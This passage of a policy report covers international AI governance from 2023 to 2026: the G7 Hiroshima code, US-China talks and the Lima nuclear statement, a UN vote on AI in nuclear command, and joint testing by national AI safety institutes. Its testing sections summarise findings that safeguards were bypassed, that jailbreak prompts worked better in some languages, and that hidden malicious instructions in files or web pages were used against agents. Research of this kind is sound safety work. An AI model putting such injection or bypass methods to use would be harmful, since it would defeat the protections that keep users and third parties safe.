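Under action 6, companies should "invest in and implement robust security controls". Much of this is about protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies should keep the weights in a secure environment with limited access and set up a programme to detect insider threats. The stated aim is to prevent unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release", so a developer that chooses to publish its own weights does not obviously breach the action.

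Action 7 covers content provenance, which is information about where a piece of content came from. "Where technically feasible", companies should attach data that identifies the service or model, though not the user. They should also "endeavor to" build tools that let people check whether an image or text came from their system.

In the actions on research, the G7 asked companies to "prioritize" research on reducing risks (action 8) and the development of AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9). Companies again "commit to" conducting and investing in safety research. Since the G7 did not say how much companies should spend, almost any company with a safety team could claim to comply.

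Under action 10, companies "are encouraged to" contribute to the development of technical standards and, where appropriate, use them. The heading of action 11, on data protection, begins with "implement", but the text below it mostly encourages companies to manage the quality of their training data and respect privacy and copyright. The text ends with the statement that organisations "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks", which is weaker than their existing legal obligation to comply.

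### How the principles and the framework differ from the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has the same eleven headings as the code, almost word for word. The principles are meant for organisations that develop or use advanced systems. The code is for developers and contains most of the detail, including the seven risks and what a transparency report should contain. The G7 published both documents on the same day, but in the principles it still promises to write a code, presumably because officials finished the principles first and didn't update them.

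Some parts of the code are weaker than the principles. The principles state that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "enable criminal misuse". The code replaces "enable" with "promote", which covers less, since a general-purpose model can enable fraud without anybody having promoted it. The principles also state that organisations should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the code mentions transparency only as one measure that companies could take.

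The Comprehensive Policy Framework combined the OECD report, the principles and the code, and added project-based cooperation. According to *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), ministers from the seven countries and the EU approved it at a videoconference in which the OECD and GPAI also took part.

The main addition in the G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 was a set of principles for all AI actors, including organisations that deploy AI and people who use it. Eleven of the principles apply to these actors "when and as relevant and appropriate". A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, has no model weights to protect, but it can watch for errors and report them. Under the twelfth principle, on the responsible use of AI, actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate,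 that of others. The ministers also encourage them to share information about new risks.

The projects mostly concerned disinformation and methods for tracing and labelling AI-generated content. The ministers also listed two smaller existing agreements: an arrangement between the United States and the EU on AI, and a partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada on AI for development. They planned to deepen such work with partners beyond the G7, but listing the two agreements did not in itself open them to new parties.

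### What the governments promised

The answers to the four questions for any agreement are fairly discouraging here. The 2023 texts are not legally binding. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the code as applying primarily to the private sector, and companies adopt it voluntarily. Universities, civil society groups and public bodies may also endorse it, so a government laboratory could, but no government promised that its own laboratories would. The principles and the code do not address military use.

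Most of the governments' promises concerned the process itself. They promised to review the texts, seek support from other governments, continue their joint projects and launch a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code. In September the ministers had also committed to "the development and deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems, but it is hard to see what this would require a government to do differently.

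No government committed to pass a law, test a model, restrict its own use of AI or tell another government about an incident. The G7 asked companies to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. This presents the code as a stopgap, but the G7 didn't promise to replace it with anything in particular or by any date.

In 2023, nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed the code. However, the governments committed to develop proposals for monitoring tools, which was specific enough for others to see whether they kept the commitment. They kept it, and the questionnaire described in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened to companies in February 2025, about fifteen months after the code. The 2023 texts set no penalty for a company that endorses the code and then ignores it, though its reputation might suffer if others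 noticed.

So the G7 asked a good deal of companies but promised little about its members' own conduct, with the commitment on monitoring as the main exception. This also made the code easy to spread, because a government that supports it, as those in the Friends Group later did, gives up little, just as a country without nuclear weapons gave up little by joining the test ban.

### Whether the code is too vague

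The most basic uncertainty is which systems the code covers. The G7 defines "advanced AI systems" as "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. This definition is circular, and its scope changes as the technology improves. A model could fall outside it within a year because better models had appeared, even if it was still just as dangerous.

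More exact definitions were possible. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same day as the code, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A threshold like this is crude and will go out of date, but a company can tell whether a model exceeds it.

The G7 also set no threshold for risk. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" or "substantial risks", and companies should respond with "appropriate mitigation". If two companies found that their new models gave amateurs real help in designing a pathogen, one might cancel the release while the other added a filter that blocked the most obvious questions and went ahead. Both could say they had followed the code, and a critic of the second company would have no agreed standard to cite. By contrast, a bank under the 1988 Basel Accord could calculate whether its capital met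 the minimum of 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

Critics have also attacked the code for being voluntary. In a June 2025 statement to G7 leaders, CAIDP welcomed the Hiroshima process as "critical progress" but argued that voluntary commitments would not provide the "legal clarity" needed to protect human rights. It urged governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. But if a parliament enacted the code word for word, companies would still have to guess what "appropriate" meant. Courts give loose legal terms such as "reasonable" a meaning over many years of cases, but no court or regulator does this for the code.

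The main defence of the loose wording is that it made agreement possible. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted at the time that the members were regulating AI in very different ways. The EU was finalising its AI Act, a binding law, while the United States was relying on an executive order. In September the ministers had accepted that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through legislation, voluntary commitments or both. A precise duty would have had to fit all these systems. With "should" and "as appropriate" in the text, seven governments and the EU went from the summit to a finished code in a little over five months, whereas the test ban talks took eight years.

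Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the framework as a promising signal that countries' approaches are converging, and note that the code aligns closely with policies the members already had. A text that contradicted those policies would have been much harder to agree on. But the speed of the agreement is less impressive because the governments hardly had to change anything.

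No one can know whether a stricter draft would have failed, but the code suggests that the reply is only partly right. In the same few months, the governments agreed on seven specific kinds of risk that companies should look for and on what a transparency report should contain. They were much less precise about when a company should hold a model back. Differences in domestic law also do not explain why the governments promised one another so little. They could have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents without having any AI rules in common, and that promise could have been non-binding, like everything else they agreed to in 2023.

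## The first US-China talks on AI and the nuclear statement, 2023 to 2024

The G7 wrote its code without China, which has some of the world's leading AI developers and a growing nuclear arsenal. On 15 November 2023, about two weeks after the code came out, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva six months later. In November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons.

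### From Woodside to Geneva

The agreement at Woodside was thin. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called it "a modest deliverable" and noted that the governments had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks, and Biden stressed that the two countries were in competition. The Chinese account was vaguer and listed AI beside other areas of cooperation such as counter-narcotics. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement in two sentences in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

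The Geneva session took place on 14 May 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, the agency that administers most US export controls on technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting and brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

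The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced AI. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the next day, the administration said it had stressed the importance of safe, secure and trustworthy systems and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which Geopolitechs' *China's readout* reproduces in Chinese and English, China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on its AI sector. These are largely export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

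Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that the session had gone badly. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper did not name the four, and the two former officials it quoted by name on the talks are American. The Chinese account confirms the protest about restrictions, but it also says that both delegations presented their views on AI's risks and what they were doing about them, and that both recognised that the technology poses risks. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cited observers who blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for hindering cooperation.

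Former American officials disagree about why the Chinese showed so little interest in runaway AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing found the danger abstract because it expected to use AI mainly in particular industries. He also thought Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most powerful systems as it claimed. He thought it had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different path. The two explanations are compatible, since a country that is behind has reason to distrust limits proposed by the leading country when that country is also restricting its supply of chips, whatever it privately thinks of the risks.

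The governments issued no joint text. They may never have planned one, since the White House had promised only an exchange of views in its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), published the day before the session. They also had little to put in one. China's main complaint was about export controls, which Washington considered a matter of national security and would not trade away. Sullivan defended the controls again in Lima, calling them narrow and saying the administration would urge its successors to keep them. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, argued soon after Geneva that the two governments could not fully separate talks on AI from the rest of their relationship.

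The separate accounts show how little the two sides were ready to say together. After one sentence about exchanging perspectives, the American statement reports only what the United States said. The Chinese account goes slightly further, reporting that both sides reaffirmed their commitment to carry out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* said the summaries hinted at the tension between the two governments.

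### The sentence agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before.

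The governments again published separate accounts, but this time they agreed on the main point. The official Chinese summary echoed the American one on nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The accounts otherwise had less in common. *Reading between the lines*, a comparison from Australia's Lowy Institute, found the Chinese text unusually direct in attributing remarks to Xi, while the American text largely repeated the previous year's apart from the nuclear sentence. That sentence does not mention AI, though the sentences before and after it do, so the commitment would also rule out letting a simple mechanical trigger launch missiles.

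It is unclear why China changed its position. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul, which the reporter said ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan declined to explain China's reasons, but said the two countries had now reached an agreement they did not have at Woodside.

### Human control of a decision, and AI in the system behind it

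The presidents' promise at Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the Los Angeles Times later described it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That decision is one step in nuclear command, control and communications, which includes everything between a sensor and a launch: the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the networks that carry their data, the staff and software that interpret it, and the links that carry an order to the forces.

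Suppose a country uses an AI model to combine satellite and radar data. One night the model reports, with 97 per cent confidence, that twelve missiles will land in fifteen minutes. It ranks three possible responses and puts an immediate counter-strike first. The president has perhaps five minutes to choose, and no independent way to check the warning. She orders the strike. It then turns out that there were no missiles and the model had misread corrupted data.

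The country has kept the Lima promise because a human made the decision, but the model supplied the president's picture of the attack, her list of options and their order. Many specialists fear something close to this. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports warnings from experts, including former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making systems and lead to hasty or misguided launches. A rule that kept AI out of nuclear command altogether would have prohibited the model, but also software that might catch a false alarm that tired officers had missed. This is one reason nuclear-armed governments might not want such a rule.

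The promise was easy to make because neither president had to give anything up. Sullivan said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, and the word "maintain" also implies that each country would continue what it was already doing. Few leaders would want to give a machine this power anyway. The presidents set no deadline, gave no agency a task and did not say what would follow a breach.

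Verification would be very hard even if both governments wanted it. States closely guard the workings of their nuclear command systems, because an enemy who understood them could try to disable them. A software change inside a bunker, unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, leaves nothing to detect from abroad. Even inspectors with full access could not easily establish whether an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation really controls the decision, though they could confirm that the officer has to press a button before a launch.

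Sullivan defended the agreement by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He thought it dangerous in the long term for two nuclear powers with advanced AI to be unable to agree on basically anything in either field, and he later called Lima "a breaking of the seal". The agreement did have some value, because a government that wanted to automate launches would now have to hide it or go back on a public statement by its own president. But no further steps followed for some time. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the incoming administration had given no assurances about the agreement. He urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested. Their attitude changed only in 2026, when alarm over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, led officials to explore reviving talks on an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

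### Britain, France and Russia

Britain and France already had a similar policy. They commit to keeping people involved in, and in control of, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments call this commitment long-standing, so it was not a response to the Lima statement. It is also broader than that statement, because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision. The Trump administration repeated the commitment with these two allies at the UN in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement. Its wording is stronger than what Biden and Xi had used, but China did not take part.

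Russia is the exception. In the same UN debate, Australia's delegate welcomed the existing commitments of nuclear powers, naming China, France, Britain and the United States. Russia argued there that declarations of this kind were premature.

Mexico had prompted the debate by proposing the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly takes note of the Lima affirmation and the French and British one, and urges other states to make similar declarations. It also "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

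The invented warning system shows how far apart these texts are.

| Text | What people must control | Does the warning system breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| British, French and US commitment | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | Probably, if nobody checks the warning |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | The whole command system, including its AI | Yes, unless people oversee the model |
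| Exclusion of AI, as in some press accounts of Lima | No AI anywhere in the system | Yes |

### How the nuclear powers voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So none of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted in favour, counting Israel, which does not confirm that it has them.

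The only reason Britain, France and the United States gave in their joint statement was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. The three governments did not object to human control, and repeated their commitment to it in the next sentence of their statement. They may also have disliked being told to publish how they put it into practice, though they did not say so. The separate United States *Explanation of vote* (2025) does not discuss the resolution. In it, the administration complained that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements".

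The United States also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported its predecessor a year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Britain, France and China were not among the ten states that opposed that resolution or abstained, so British and French resistance seems to have been specific to nuclear command.

Russia explained its position at greater length in a speech recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider strategic balance, and that the discussion belonged mainly among countries with nuclear weapons. He added that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment could be interpreted in different ways. This last point is serious,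 and Switzerland, which voted in favour, made a related criticism. Its delegate said the text did not address what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Four other nuclear powers still stated a policy of their own despite the lack of a shared definition.

The resolution asked China for much more than Xi had accepted in Lima. It extended human control from a single decision to the whole command system and called for published doctrine. China is wary of such calls, and in the same debate its delegate objected to the nuclear transparency language in a separate resolution proposed by Japan. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes on Mexico's text.

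States without nuclear weapons were also divided. Japan and Australia both rely on American nuclear protection. Japan abstained and called for a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities, while Australia made a similar criticism but voted in favour. In a separate vote, 47 states abstained on a paragraph about technical flaws such as hallucinations and bias. Switzerland abstained because the paragraph seemed to confuse the general risks of digital systems with those specific to AI.

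Mexico had already made concessions to win support. It consulted other governments from July and proposed no new body or spending. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had refused to support it anyway.

UNCTAD had found something similar in the failed investment talks of the 1990s, where governments resisted terms in a multilateral text that they had accepted in bilateral ones. However, Mexico attached larger demands to the Lima sentence, so the vote does not show that the nuclear powers would refuse the narrower promise. China, the United States, Britain and France have all affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would require only Russia to agree to something new. Such a statement would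 be much easier to obtain than the policies Mexico asked for, but it would still permit the warning system that misled the president.

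## Agreements between national AI safety institutes, 2024 to 2026

Three days after Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about nuclear weapons, the American and British governments published a report on an AI model that their AI safety institutes had both tested before its release. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, and both countries had announced theirs in November 2023. Over the next two years, such institutes signed bilateral agreements and formed a network of ten members. They also tried running the same tests on the same model to see whether their results would match, but at first the results differed.

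### The US-UK memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding to align the two countries' scientific approaches to testing, according to the US Department of Commerce. The two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). They also planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, share information and explore staff exchanges.

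The British government published this list as a summary of "key elements" and did not reproduce the signed text. Donelan's statement to UK Parliament (2024) repeated much of the list almost word for word. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the full memorandum contains firmer duties. In the summary, the governments agree only to "explore" sending staff abroad, which doesn't commit them to sending anyone. Judging by the summary, the joint test is the only promise specific enough to check.

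The two sides also agreed to share information only as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow. Contracts matter because much of what an institute knows comes from companies. For example, a developer might show the British institute an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and the institute might find that the model gives useful help with a cyberattack. Under the memorandum, the institute could tell its American partner only if the agreement with the developer permitted it.

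The two governments said from the start that they would develop similar collaborations with other countries and work with them on international standards for testing. Several more bilateral agreements followed, and Britain had already made one with a French research institute.

| Date | Partners | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | UK institute and Inria, a French public research institute | Research on AI safety |
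| May 2024 | UK and Canada | Shared expertise, staff secondments, joint research |
| November 2024 | UK and Singapore | Research, testing, shared standards |
| November 2024 | EU and Singapore | Information exchange, joint testing, standards |

### Two joint tests before release

The American and British institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before its release on 22 October 2024. In its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, Anthropic presented the joint test as part of its work with outside experts. The memorandum between the two governments had not given the institutes a right to test models, so both relied on the companies' consent. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed an agreement that let the American institute examine major new models before and after release. A company could have given one institute access and refused the other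 without either government breaking its commitments under the memorandum.

The US and UK institutes divided the work of testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests", which covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The institutes published an overview in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, released by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. Their full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes their methods, including an automated grader that the US institute developed to judge whether the safeguards worked. Both institutes found ways around the safeguards they tested.

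That December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. This time they tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

Dividing the work let each institute use its own specialists and its own unpublished questions, which developers could not have used in training. But when two institutes run different tests, neither can confirm the other's result. If the British tests had made a model look dangerous and the American tests had not, the cause could have been the model, the questions or a coding error. Any serious agreement would require governments to rely on each other's tests, and to do that they need to know how much the institutes' results would differ on the same questions.

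### A network in place of 45 agreements

On 20 and 21 November 2024, ten AI safety institutes and similar government offices met in San Francisco to launch an international network. The European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network, which did not include China, built on a statement of intent from the AI summit in Seoul that May.

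Ten members would need 45 bilateral agreements to connect every pair. In a network, they can agree on a method once, without each pair having to revise its own agreement. The European Commission hoped that members would eventually reach "a state of complementary testing", in which they could presumably divide up the work and use one another's results.

The network replaces the bilateral agreements only for work that all ten members can see, since two close allies may exchange findings about an unreleased model that they would not show to the other eight. The US-UK memorandum probably helped shape the network's first project. In it, the two governments had promised a joint test on a publicly accessible model, and in autumn 2024 they carried one out with Singapore on the network's behalf.

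### Three rounds of joint testing

| Round | Models | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | US, UK, Singapore |
| Published February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| Published July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
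| Published July 2025: cyberattacks | Two unnamed open models | Not part of the design | UK, EU, Australia |

The first round of testing showed most clearly how much institutes' results can differ. American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on a standard set of school mathematics problems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The American team recorded 96.4 per cent correct answers and the British team 94.8, but the Singaporean team recorded only 89.9.

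The teams compared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap in scores to two details of the test setup, the limit on answer length and the way each team's software extracted the final number from the model's reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

The second test produced a larger gap between the teams' scores, which debugging could not remove because no team had made a mistake. The model had to answer questions about a passage, including some that the passage did not answer, so the test partly measured how often the model made up answers. The American team wrote detailed instructions and asked the model to reason first. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, to which Singapore added four examples. On a combined measure of accuracy, the model scored 82.7 per cent for the American team, 77.5 for the Singaporean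 team and 73.3 for the British team.

If a treaty had required a score of 80 per cent on this test before a company could release a model, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore. An agreement with a numerical threshold would need to specify how much effort testers should put into getting a model's best performance, as well as which questions they ask. The institutes knew that these tests were almost too easy for leading models. Tests for dangerous abilities leave testers more choices, so the gaps between institutes' results could well be wider.

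The second round tested safeguards in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the round's leaders. According to Korea AISI, the round also used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of the language tests. Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore tested the two models on them in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

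People who knew each language then judged whether the responses were safe and relevant. On average they accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were usually somewhat worse outside English. Tricks worked especially well in some languages. In Japan's run, they succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3 per cent in English.

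A third model also graded every response, and it disagreed with the human graders in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages. The highest rate was 18.9 per cent, for Japanese. The grading model often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt named a man, gave his address and asked whether a lock of his hair would work for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The grading model approved this response, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

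Human graders also had to use their judgement about what was unsafe, even though their governments had agreed on written criteria, and they sometimes disagreed because of where they lived. Canada's team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and found that some prompts meant to test misuse no longer did so. In another case, French graders thought a response about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while English graders found a similar response too vague.

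In the third round, the members tested AI agents, systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction.

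One model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These figures reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not operate the tools. Canada's team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, and suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two automated graders' judgements differed from people's in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and that the graders were too lenient in most languages.

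Britain led the cyberattack strand, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran the tests. The testers changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of challenge set affected the results most. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), barely helped. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four failures in ten attempts, so a government that read only the final score would have underestimated the model.

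Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves on one result. In their statistical analysis, more randomness in the output harmed the first model and didn't affect the second, but their list of findings reverses this. UK AISI's summary repeats the version in the list. Ten governments published this contradiction about two unnamed open models, so an agreement that attached consequences to test results would need somebody to check the reports.

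### New names and a narrower programme

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on UK AISI's (2024) post about the Claude test. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to help industry develop voluntary standards.

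The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when members met in San Diego (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was to build trust.

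According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American member, CAISI, takes part for a different reason: to promote practices that support innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Given that aim, the United States seems very unlikely to invite China to join.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most of the consensus is basic good practice, such as deciding what to measure before testing, reporting uncertainty, and explaining methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The open questions reveal more about the limits of cooperation. For example, members had not settled how much information testers should share when sharing it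 might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

The members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guidance for independent testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute also published a post on the subject, arguing for openness about methods while withholding sensitive material such as data on weapons. The members plan to work on agents next.

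*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses problems from the joint rounds. Under the guidance, testers should grade answers in the same way when they compare models. They may vary the prompts to find a model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. The American and British teams of 2024 could both defend their choices under this advice if they stated their aims, but they would still get different numbers. Testers should also check automated graders against human judgement on a sample of answers.

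Members limited the guidance to existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of what models can do. They left out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, which are the tests that governments worried about hackers or amateur weapon-makers would want. They also left out how to interpret results, so governments can't use the guidance to decide what score should worry them.

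Voluntary methods can still gain some force if regulators use them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A company could use the network's guidance to help meet that requirement, even if the ten members sign no further agreements.

### The technology deals of 2025

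The Trump administration also signed broader agreements, called Technology Prosperity Deals, with three members of the network: Britain on 18 September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. All three are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other fields such as quantum computing.

The AI sections mainly cover research, investment and exports, but each also provides for cooperation between CAISI and the partner's institute. The British text mentions best practice in measurement, a better understanding of the most capable models, and exchanges of staff. Much of this was already in the 2024 memorandum. The later deals confirmed that a new administration wanted the cooperation to continue and tied it to security and innovation. None of them requires a government to test a model before release or warn its partner about a dangerous result.

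The United States and Britain had linked their deal to progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025, within three months of the signing, press reports said that American officials had paused the deal because they were dissatisfied with the trade talks. Their complaints, which included Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards, were unrelated to AI safety. The reports did not concern the agreements with Japan and South Korea.

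The institutes kept working together despite the reported pause. In February 2026, two months after it, CAISI and its British counterpart both published the network's points of consensus. Their collaboration had begun in 2024 and did not depend on the new deal.

### Does technical cooperation survive political change?

Supporters of cooperation between agencies often argue that it can outlast the politicians who begin it, because specialists have practical reasons to keep talking. The record gives this argument some support. A Conservative government signed the memorandum for Britain, and a Labour government was in office when the joint tests took place. Donald Trump replaced Biden two months after the San Francisco meeting. American officials nonetheless attended the network's meeting in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and hosted the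 one in San Diego. All ten members were still in the network in the summer of 2026.

The American role in joint testing shrank after the first round, which the United States helped to lead. Neither Vij and colleagues nor Seah and colleagues list it among the participants in the later rounds, although the testers in the third round used code that CAISI had written. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office, Yoo (2025) reported that the institutes of Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were already testing the models for the second round, so members had probably divided up that work under Biden. Trump's policy might explain the American absence from the third round, but so might a shortage of staff or an ordinary division of labour.

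Political change had a clearer effect on the purpose of the cooperation. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on two leading models that they had tested before release. In 2026 the network mainly produced advice on running existing tests. The two institutes also continued to work with companies, and in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described security testing they had done with the institutes. That work depends on the companies' consent, as it did in 2024, and the network is not involved.

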